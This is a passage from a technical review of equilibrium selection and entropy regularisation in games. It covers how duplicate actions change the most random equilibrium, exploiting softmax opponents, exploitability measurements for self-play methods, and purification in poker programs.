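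Results against flawed opponents thus give little support for choosing the most random equilibrium. The only measured advantage depends on the type of mistake the opponent makes, and no advantage was possible in the matrix games.

### Copies of an action change the most random equilibrium

Entropy depends on how many actions a game lists, including duplicates, so copying an action can change the recommended strategy without changing anything of strategic importance. Suppose the matching-pennies game has two identical safe rows instead of one. The most random equilibrium now gives each of the four rows a probability of 1/4, so the total probability of playing safe rises from 1/3 to 1/2. With three copies it is 3/5.

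This conflicts with a claim by Balduzzi and colleagues, who use the maximum-entropy equilibrium to rate game-playing programs. A program's rating is its average result, on a log-odds scale, against an equilibrium mixture of all the programs, and their main theorem states that adding copies of a program does not affect the ratings. Their proof shows that the copies can share the original's probability in any proportion, and that merging the copies in any equilibrium gives an equilibrium of the original game. If the original game has only one equilibrium, as in their rock-paper-scissors example, the copies' total probability is fixed, and maximising entropy only determines how they share it. If the original game has several equilibria, maximising entropy can also change that total.

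In a small example, program A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, while D draws with everyone. E loses to A, B and C by 1 on the log-odds scale and draws with D. In equilibrium, A, B and C have the same probability x, D has the rest and E has none. The most random equilibrium has x = 1/4, which gives E a rating of −0.75. Adding a copy of D lowers x to 1/5 and raises E's rating to −0.60.

In a zero-sum game, the choice of equilibrium affects how well a player does against blunders, but not the guaranteed payoff. In other games, it can affect every player's payoff. Suppose two players each receive 3 if both choose option A, 2 if both choose option B, and nothing if they differ. A is the better choice if the other player chooses it with a probability above 0.4. If the players start from uniform play and gradually lower the temperature, they settle on A. But if each player also has a second copy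 of B, uniform play gives A a probability of only 1/3, so B is the better choice. The same procedure then ends with both players choosing B and receiving 2 instead of 3.

In *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) identify this problem and measure it in a three-player game. One player picks a prompt, and the other two each pick a language model to answer it. The game used 500 prompts and 17 models, and another copy of one of the models judged the answers. Liu and colleagues then added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. The model's position fell sharply under Elo, the chess rating system, which depends on average results. The equilibrium rankings also changed when they used Shannon entropy to select the equilibrium.

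Their solution is a measure called affinity entropy, which takes the similarity between actions into account. For exact copies, its simplest version is

1 − Σ (total probability of each group of copies)²

so a group of copies counts as a single action. With this measure, the rankings stayed the same even after they had added 500 copied prompts. In the matching-pennies game, it would keep the probability of playing safe at 1/3 however many safe rows there are. This makes the choice consistent, but it still takes no account of which blunders the opponent is likely to make.

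### Strategies tuned to a noisy opponent

A player who expects a particular kind of opponent can give up the equilibrium guarantee to try to earn more. *Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games* (Milec, Černý and colleagues, 2020) studies opponents who respond to the player's strategy with a softmax, as in the logit model of human mistakes. It considers two ways to play against them. In a quantal Nash equilibrium, the player's strategy is a best response to the opponent's softmax reply. In a quantal Stackelberg equilibrium, the player commits to the strategy that earns the most given the opponent's softmax reply to it.

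The two-by-two game from the earlier sections shows the difference. Here, the column player responds to the row player's actual probabilities with a softmax at τ = 1.

| Row player's strategy | Probability of row 1 | Payoff against the softmax opponent | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.20 |
| Quantal Stackelberg | 0.440 | 0.210 | 0.12 |
| Quantal Nash | 0.481 | 0.200 | 0.04 |
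| Entropy-regularised, τ = 1 | 0.489 | 0.196 | 0.02 |
| Uniform | 0.500 | 0.189 | 0 |

The best commitment earns only 5% more than the Nash strategy and gives up 40% of the guarantee. The quantal Nash strategy gives up most of the guarantee and earns nothing extra, because the softmax reply leaves the row player indifferent between the rows. The entropy-regularised strategy is designed for exactly this type of opponent, yet it earns less against it than the Nash strategy. This is because it is chosen for its payoff against the opponent's current mixture plus a bonus for randomness, not to earn as much as possible.

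Milec and colleagues prove that for every softmax opponent there is a zero-sum game in which the quantal Nash strategy earns less than the unique Nash strategy. The best commitment can also include a strictly dominated action, because playing it can make the opponent's options look more alike and so lead to more mistakes. Computing the best commitment is NP-hard in sequential games with hidden information, even zero-sum ones.

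For large games they therefore propose a compromise called restricted quantal response, in which the training opponent plays a softmax response with some probability and a best response otherwise. They tested it on a version of Goofspiel, a bidding card game, with almost 100 million possible sequences of play. In the table, the gain is what each strategy earns above the game value against the softmax opponent.

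| Strategy | Gain | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate Nash | 1.19 | 0.12 |
| Tuned to the softmax opponent | 2.36 | 4.05 |
| Restricted quantal response | 2.41 | 3.85 |

Restricted quantal response earned twice as much as the approximate Nash strategy, but it was more than 30 times as exploitable. If the opponent is either the expected softmax player or a best responder, restricted quantal response earns more on average than the Nash strategy only if the softmax player is at least 75% likely.

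A player can sometimes exploit mistakes without taking this kind of risk. Milec and colleagues note that Nash strategies can earn different amounts against the same flawed opponent, so they searched for the one that earned the most and compared their tuned strategies with it. In smaller random games, the tuned strategies still earned more. But a player with several equilibria can keep the full guarantee by choosing the one that profits most from the expected mistakes. In Kuhn poker, for example, a player who expects the opponent to fold too many kings should bluff with probability 1/3, which is as safe as the most random equilibrium and gains two thirds more from that mistake.

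## In large games, does randomness make a player harder to exploit?

Randomness during training makes a player harder to exploit, up to a point. In the largest test so far, programs trained with a fairly strong entropy bonus were less exploitable than programs trained with a weak one. But poker programs have often played better after their designers removed some of the randomness from the finished strategy, and one of them also became less exploitable.

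### Two ways to approximate a large game

Two-player limit Texas hold'em, in which bet sizes are fixed, has about 10¹⁸ game states. *Strategy Purification and Thresholding* (Ganzfried, Sandholm and Waugh, 2012) reports that the best equilibrium-finding algorithms of the time could handle about 10¹². Poker researchers therefore worked in three steps.

1. Build a smaller game that resembles the full one, for example by treating similar hands as the same hand.
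2. Find an approximate equilibrium of the smaller game.
3. Play that strategy in the full game.

The other approach is self-play. A neural network chooses the moves for both sides, and a learning algorithm makes moves more likely if they turned out better than expected. Algorithms that adjust the probabilities directly like this are called policy-gradient methods. Self-play doesn't need a smaller version of the game, but training covers only a tiny share of the possible positions, so the network has to generalise to the rest. Without regularisation, the two sides' strategies can also cycle as each adapts to the other, as in the two-by-two game.

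Both approaches produce strategies whose distance from equilibrium nobody knows in advance, so researchers have to measure it.

### How to measure exploitability in a large game

The exact method computes a best response by working backwards from the end of the game. At each information state (everything a player has seen so far), the program weights the possible hidden situations by how likely the other player's strategy makes them. It then picks the move that earns the most on average. The calculation is simple, but it has to cover the whole game.

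Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2026), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, made it practical to compute exploitability exactly in five games with up to 29 billion states. They describe each player's strategy by the probabilities of whole sequences of moves, which takes about a thousand times less space than the full game tree. The expected payoff is xᵀAy, as in a matrix game, where x and y are the two players' strategies and A contains the payoffs. The program calculates the entries of A as it needs them instead of storing them. It computes Ay, then finds the best x against y in a single backward pass. On their machine this took 11 seconds for the smallest game and 27 to 47 seconds for the others, while OpenSpiel, the standard software library, ran out of memory at 256 gigabytes.

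Rudolph and colleagues define exploitability as half the gap, which is the average score of a best-responding opponent that plays each side half of the time. A win in these games scores 1 and a loss scores −1, so exploitability ranges from 0 for an equilibrium to 1 for a strategy that always loses to its best response.

In still larger games, researchers freeze the strategy and train a new program to beat it. The attacker's winnings are a lower bound on the strategy's exploitability. Large winnings therefore show a real weakness, but a strategy that loses nothing may still be exploitable, because the attacker may have learned poorly.

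Many papers report the results of matches between programs, which can mislead because A may beat B and B beat C while C beats A. Many others report exact exploitability in very small games such as Leduc hold'em, which has 936 information states. A program can visit each state there many times and learn almost exact probabilities, but in a large game it needs to find reasonable moves in positions it has never seen.

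### Seven thousand training runs

Rudolph and colleagues use five games, each with between 6 and 27 million information states. In liar's dice, each player secretly rolls two five-sided dice, and the players take turns making higher and higher claims about all four dice. The other four games are classical and "abrupt" versions of tic-tac-toe and of Hex, a game about connecting opposite edges of a board. All four use three-by-three boards, and neither player sees the other's pieces. A player who tries an occupied cell tries again in the classical versions but loses the turn in the abrupt ones.

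Rudolph and colleagues compared seven learning methods. PPO, its relative PPG, and magnetic mirror descent are general-purpose policy-gradient methods that include a bonus for randomness. Magnetic mirror descent also has a fixed pull towards a reference. The fourth method, R-NaD, resets its reference during training. The other three are neural versions of older game-solving methods.

- NFSP learns a best response to the average of its own past strategies.
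- PSRO keeps a pool of strategies and repeatedly adds a best response to an equilibrium mixture of the pool.
- ESCHER is based on counterfactual regret minimisation.

They tried 50 random settings for each combination of game and method and ran each setting three times, for a total of 5,250 runs. They then ran the five best settings of each combination ten more times, adding 1,750 runs. Every run lasted 10 million steps.

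The three general-purpose methods had the lowest exploitability and were roughly equal. R-NaD and NFSP matched them in a few cases but usually did worse, and ESCHER was never competitive. A typical PSRO run in the four board games ended with an exploitability of at least 0.98, so a best-responding opponent won almost every game. Direct matches gave a similar order. The table shows magnetic mirror descent's average winnings per game against the three older methods.

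| Game | Information states | Value for the first player | Against NFSP | Against ESCHER | Against PSRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's dice | 15.7 million | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Dark Hex | 6.1 million | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| Abrupt dark Hex | 27.3 million | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 6.0 million | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 23.3 million | 0.55 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.28 |

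The first player in dark Hex can always win without randomising. Rudolph and colleagues proved this by playing one fixed plan against a uniformly random opponent. Such an opponent makes every possible sequence of moves with some probability, so a plan that wins against it with certainty wins against every opponent. In this game, entropy can help the first player learn, but it can only make the player's actual play worse.

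### How much entropy worked best

In the same runs, Rudolph and colleagues varied the entropy coefficient, the weight on the entropy bonus, for the three general-purpose methods. They drew it at random from seven values between about 0.006 and 0.4. Averaged over the games, coefficients between 0.05 and 0.2 gave the lowest exploitability. Popular software libraries set the coefficient between 0 and 0.01 by default, because their users mostly train a single agent in a fixed environment. These low defaults may explain why earlier papers found that PPO failed in games with hidden information.

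Because each run's coefficient was chosen at random, independently of the other settings, the coefficient probably caused the difference. Exploitability was also calculated exactly, so the result doesn't depend on having a strong enough attacker to find the player's weaknesses. For both reasons, the experiment is the best evidence that entropy helps in large games.

These programs divide their payoff estimates by the estimates' standard deviation before adding the bonus. The effective value of the temperature τ in the formulas is therefore roughly the coefficient times that standard deviation, and it changes during training, so a coefficient of 0.1 does not mean τ = 0.1 in units of the game's payoffs.

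The strategies were also far from equilibrium. In a check of their software, Rudolph and colleagues measured magnetic mirror descent's approximate exploitability at about 0.14 in phantom tic-tac-toe and 0.20 in abrupt dark Hex. A good conventional solver, which stores a separate entry for every information state, reached 0.0004 and 0.001 in the same games. The remaining exploitability could come from the entropy bonus, too little training or the network's limits, and the experiment cannot separate these causes. All the methods seemed to improve further after 10 million steps, so the best coefficient for a longer run may well be lower.

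Rudolph and colleagues also caution that four of the five games are similar, that they tested only one version of each older method, and that other settings might have suited those methods better. No run had a coefficient of exactly zero.

### Stratego and Generals.io

The best-known programs trained with regularisation play Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of about 10³³ possible ways. Nobody can compute an exact best response in a game of this size, so the evidence comes from matches.

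DeepNash learned by self-play with R-NaD, which kept the learning from cycling, and used no search during play. It reached the all-time top three on Gravon, an online platform where it played human experts. Its designers had removed unlikely moves, so the program that earned this ranking was less random than the strategy R-NaD produces.

Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) went further with the program Ataraxos, presented in *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*. Kubicek and colleagues describe how it uses regularisation. During training, a KL penalty pulls the strategy towards a reference, as in DeepNash. During play, the program improves its trained strategy at each decision by simulating one more learning step. The size of that step limits how far the strategy can move and therefore how much more exploitable it can become.

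Winning matches doesn't show that either program is hard to exploit, and we can't tell from either one how a different amount of randomness would have changed the results. Other methods can also win. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program for an online strategy game with hidden information, using plain policy-gradient self-play and rewarding only wins and losses. It came first in all ten weekly rankings of a two-month trial and beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and by 32 to 18. A moving average of the network's parameters consistently played better than the latest parameters. Averaging may damp the same cycles that regularisation does, but the match results can't confirm this.

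### Extra training during play

Kubicek and colleagues tested whether regularisation protects a program that keeps learning during a game. The program starts from a trained strategy, the blueprint, and spends a few seconds at each decision improving it for the current position. This requires an assumption about how the opponent reached that position, usually that the opponent also followed the blueprint.

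One of their test games shows why this is dangerous. Each player chooses heads or tails, and player 1 wins 1 if both choose heads, 2 if both choose tails and nothing otherwise. In equilibrium both choose heads with probability 2/3, and player 1 wins 2/3 on average. Suppose player 1's blueprint is exact but player 2's blueprint plays heads with probability 0.66. Tails then looks slightly better for player 1, averaging 0.68 against 0.66 for heads. The table shows what player 1 does under different kinds of regularisation, with a weight of 0.2 on the KL penalty, the weight Kubicek and colleagues used.

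| Player 1's new strategy | Probability of heads | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Best response, no penalty | 0 | 0.67 |
| Penalty towards uniform play | 0.475 | 0.19 |
| Penalty towards the blueprint | 0.644 | 0.02 |

An error of less than 0.01 in the blueprint leads the unregularised player to a strategy that wins nothing against an opponent who always chooses heads. Uniform regularisation prevents most of the damage, and regularisation towards the blueprint prevents almost all of it.

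Kubicek and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments on this game and rock-paper-scissors, starting from blueprints with exploitability below 0.02. When the reference stayed fixed at the blueprint, the new strategy stayed close to equilibrium. When the reference moved with the strategy, as in normal R-NaD training, the strategy gradually approached the exploitable best response. In rock-paper-scissors, lowering the penalty's weight brought the strategy closer to that best response.

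They then applied extra training at every decision in three small games where they could compute exploitability: Leduc hold'em, a five-card version of Goofspiel and a tiny version of Battleship. For each game, they used one blueprint each from the start, middle and end of training. Every method they tried made the weak blueprints less exploitable. The best method for these was an older technique that lets the opponent choose, at the start of the current position, between continuing and taking a fixed payoff, which removes the need to guess the opponent's past play. With the strongest blueprints in Leduc and Goofspiel, that technique made the strategy slightly more exploitable, probably because of noise and too little time.

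In larger versions of Battleship and Goofspiel, Kubicek and colleagues could measure only match results. Programs with extra training won over 80% of Battleship games against an opponent without it, even though the opponent's blueprint had received the same additional computing time. Against such opponents, every method that took many learning steps in the 10 or 30 seconds allowed per decision did better than the single-step method Ataraxos uses.

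These experiments support regularisation, but mainly because the reference was a good strategy. In rock-paper-scissors a good strategy is also close to uniform, so it is hard to tell whether regularisation helps by adding randomness or by keeping the player close to a good strategy. The coin game distinguishes these two explanations.

### When a better model gives a worse strategy

A program that solves a smaller game can similarly go wrong by adapting too closely to an opponent who exists only in that game. Ganzfried and colleagues use a more general form of the following game.

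| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 2 | 0 | −4 |
| **Down** | 0 | 1 | −1 |

In a game with two rows and three columns, the row player should always choose down, which guarantees −1, the value of the game. If a simplified game leaves out the right column and the top row, the player can only choose down and so happens to be unexploitable. If the simplified game includes the top row but still leaves out the right column, its equilibrium chooses up with probability 1/3. This strategy would earn 2/3 if the right column did not exist, but in the full game it guarantees only −2. Adding the top row makes the simplified game more accurate but raises the player's exploitability from 0 to 1.

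This happens because the model is missing a column, which represents one of the opponent's options. If the model includes all the opponent's options, solving it maximises the player's true guarantee among the strategies the model allows, so allowing more strategies can never lower that guarantee. If the model omits some of the opponent's options, the player maximises the wrong quantity, and allowing more strategies can lower the true guarantee.

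In poker, too, a strategy computed with more detailed information about the cards can lose more. Ganzfried and colleagues computed strategies for Leduc hold'em with different simplifications for the two players, then matched them against an equilibrium opponent. In one set, the modelled opponent could not tell its cards apart before the second round. A player who could only tell a king from the other cards lost 80 thousandths of a small bet per hand, while one who could tell all three cards apart lost 156 thousandths.

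Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues showed in *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games* (2009) that a strategy can become more exploitable when the simplified game used to compute it is made more detailed. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues found a related effect in limit Texas hold'em in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (2011). As the solver ran longer, the strategy kept getting closer to equilibrium in the simplified game, but after a while it became more exploitable in the full one. This resembles overfitting in statistics, where a model that fits its data too closely predicts new data badly.

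### Rounding towards a pure strategy

Ganzfried and colleagues argued that the exact probabilities in a simplified game's equilibrium are partly the result of overfitting, and that a player should keep only their main features. They tested two ways to do this. Purification always plays the most likely action, and splits the probability equally between any that tie. Thresholding sets every probability below a cut-off to zero and scales up the rest. Small probabilities are the most suspect, because they may come from the simplification or from a solver that hasn't finished.

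In the example above, purification changes a strategy that plays up one third of the time and down two thirds of the time into one that always plays down, which is correct. In the two-by-two game, however, it changes the equilibrium p = 0.4 into always playing row 2, which raises the exploitability from 0 to 1.2.

They first tested purification on 1.5 million random 4×4 games with payoffs between −1 and 1. For each game they deleted the last row and column, solved the remaining 3×3 game, and played the resulting row strategy against the column player's equilibrium strategy for the full game.

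| Result | Value |
|---|---|
| Average payoff without purification | −0.0549 |
| Average payoff with purification | −0.0510 |
| Games where purification helped | 17.4% |
| Games where purification hurt | 11.5% |
| Games where it made no difference | 71.1% |

The improvement is small but much larger than the statistical error. Ganzfried and colleagues could not explain it and left a proof as an open problem.

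A large share of games were unchanged because an equilibrium opponent makes the player indifferent between all the actions that the player's own equilibrium strategy uses. If the simplified strategy uses only those actions, it earns the same however it mixes them, even if it always plays the same one. For the same reason, this test cannot detect predictability. In the two-by-two game, always playing row 2 earns the full 0.2 against the equilibrium opponent but −1 against a best-responding opponent.

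They used the same kind of opponent in Leduc hold'em. Purification improved 19 of 24 strategies. The best unpurified strategy lost 43.8 thousandths of a small bet per hand, and the best purified one lost 1.9. The five that got worse all came from games in which at least one player could not tell any cards apart before the second round. Higher thresholds generally worked better, and every strategy that purification improved did best with full purification.

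In the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition, Ganzfried and colleagues entered two versions of the same no-limit program, one purified and one with a threshold of 0.15. The purified version won the division that ranked programs by total winnings, while the other came third in the division that eliminated programs one at a time. The purified version also beat the other in direct play and did better against every other program except one. However, 15 of the 17 programs whose designers described them played fixed strategies and made no attempt to exploit anyone, and being predictable does little harm against such opponents.

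### What rounding does to exploitability

Ganzfried and colleagues also report the exact exploitability of two programs, their own GS6 and the University of Alberta's Hyperborean, in the full game of limit Texas hold'em. The figures are in thousandths of a big blind per hand, and a player who folds every hand loses 750.

| Cut-off | GS6 | Hyperborean |
|---|---|---|
| None | 463.6 | 235.2 |
| 0.05 | 326.1 | 243.7 |
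| 0.15 | 318.5 | 258.5 |
| 0.25 | 335.0 | 277.8 |
| Full purification | 349.9 | 437.2 |

Every amount of rounding reduced GS6's exploitability, and a cut-off of 0.15 reduced it by 31%. Every amount increased Hyperborean's exploitability, and full purification nearly doubled it. Ganzfried and colleagues suggest that GS6 came from a coarser simplified game, so more of its small probabilities were errors. They add that a moderate cut-off might be best because a strategy with too little randomness reveals the player's cards through its bets, while one with no rounding keeps the errors of the simplified game.

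A change to the earlier three-column example shows the risk of rounding. Suppose the omitted column punishes down instead of up, giving the player −1 for up and −4 for down. The value is still −1, and the player, who cannot see this column, finds the same strategy. The next table gives the exploitability of three strategies from the simplified game in both versions.

| Strategy | Probability of up | Omitted column punishes up | Omitted column punishes down | Worse case |
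|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium of the simplified game | 0.333 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Same game with an entropy bonus, τ = 1 | 0.522 | 1.57 | 1.43 | 1.57 |
| Purified equilibrium | 0 | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

All three strategies have an average exploitability of 1.5 if the two versions are equally likely. The entropy bonus hedges between the versions and has the lowest worst-case exploitability, while purification relies entirely on the simplified game having favoured the right action. Purification therefore helps on average only if the omitted options tend to punish unlikely actions more than likely ones. This is true of GS6 but not of Hyperborean.

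### Randomness in training and randomness in play

During self-play, an entropy bonus stops the strategies from cycling and keeps the program trying every move, so that the network learns how good the unlikely ones are. Neither benefit requires the finished program to keep playing bad moves, so a designer can train with the bonus and then remove moves with small probabilities, as DeepNash's designers did.

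Whether this works depends on why the trained strategy is exploitable. The next table shows the effect of rounding regularised strategies at τ = 0.2 in three of the small games from earlier sections. In the first, one of 1,000 actions earns 1 more than the rest. In the second, the row player can play safe or take a gamble that loses if the column player picks one particular column out of 1,000. The third is the two-by-two game.

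| Game | Exploitability, no rounding | Cut-off of 0.05 | Full purification |
|---|---|---|---|
| One good action among 1,000 | 0.87 | 0 | 0 |
| Safe option or gamble | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Two-by-two game | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.20 |

In the first game, the whole loss comes from leftover probability on bad actions. The good action has a probability of 0.13 and each bad one less than 0.001, so any sensible cut-off removes the loss. In the second game, the player gambles too often because it trained against a random opponent. Rounding cannot correct that, and purification makes the player gamble every time. In the third game, the player needs to mix, and purification removes the mixture.

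Each published experiment tests only part of this. Rudolph and colleagues varied the bonus and measured exact exploitability, but the strategies they measured still contained the randomness from training. Their best range of 0.05 to 0.2 is therefore a compromise between easier learning and worse moves, and the best bonus could be higher for a program that later rounds its strategy. The matches played by DeepNash, Ataraxos and the Generals.io program do not separate these two effects, because each tested a finished program as a whole.

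The limit hold'em figures do isolate the effect of randomness in play, because each column of that table starts from one strategy and changes only the rounding. But the table covers only two programs, both from simplified games, and they show opposite effects. The coin-game and rock-paper-scissors experiments of Kubicek and colleagues isolate the effect of staying close to a reference, not of playing randomly.

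A direct test would train programs with several entropy coefficients, round each finished strategy with several cut-offs, and compute the exact exploitability of every combination. Rudolph and colleagues' software needs less than two minutes for each calculation, so the measurements would take little time compared with the training. If rounding lowered exploitability most for the programs with the largest bonuses, this would confirm that the bonus helps learning while its leftover randomness hurts play. If rounding made those programs more exploitable, the randomness in their finished strategies would be helping them, as it helps Hyperborean.
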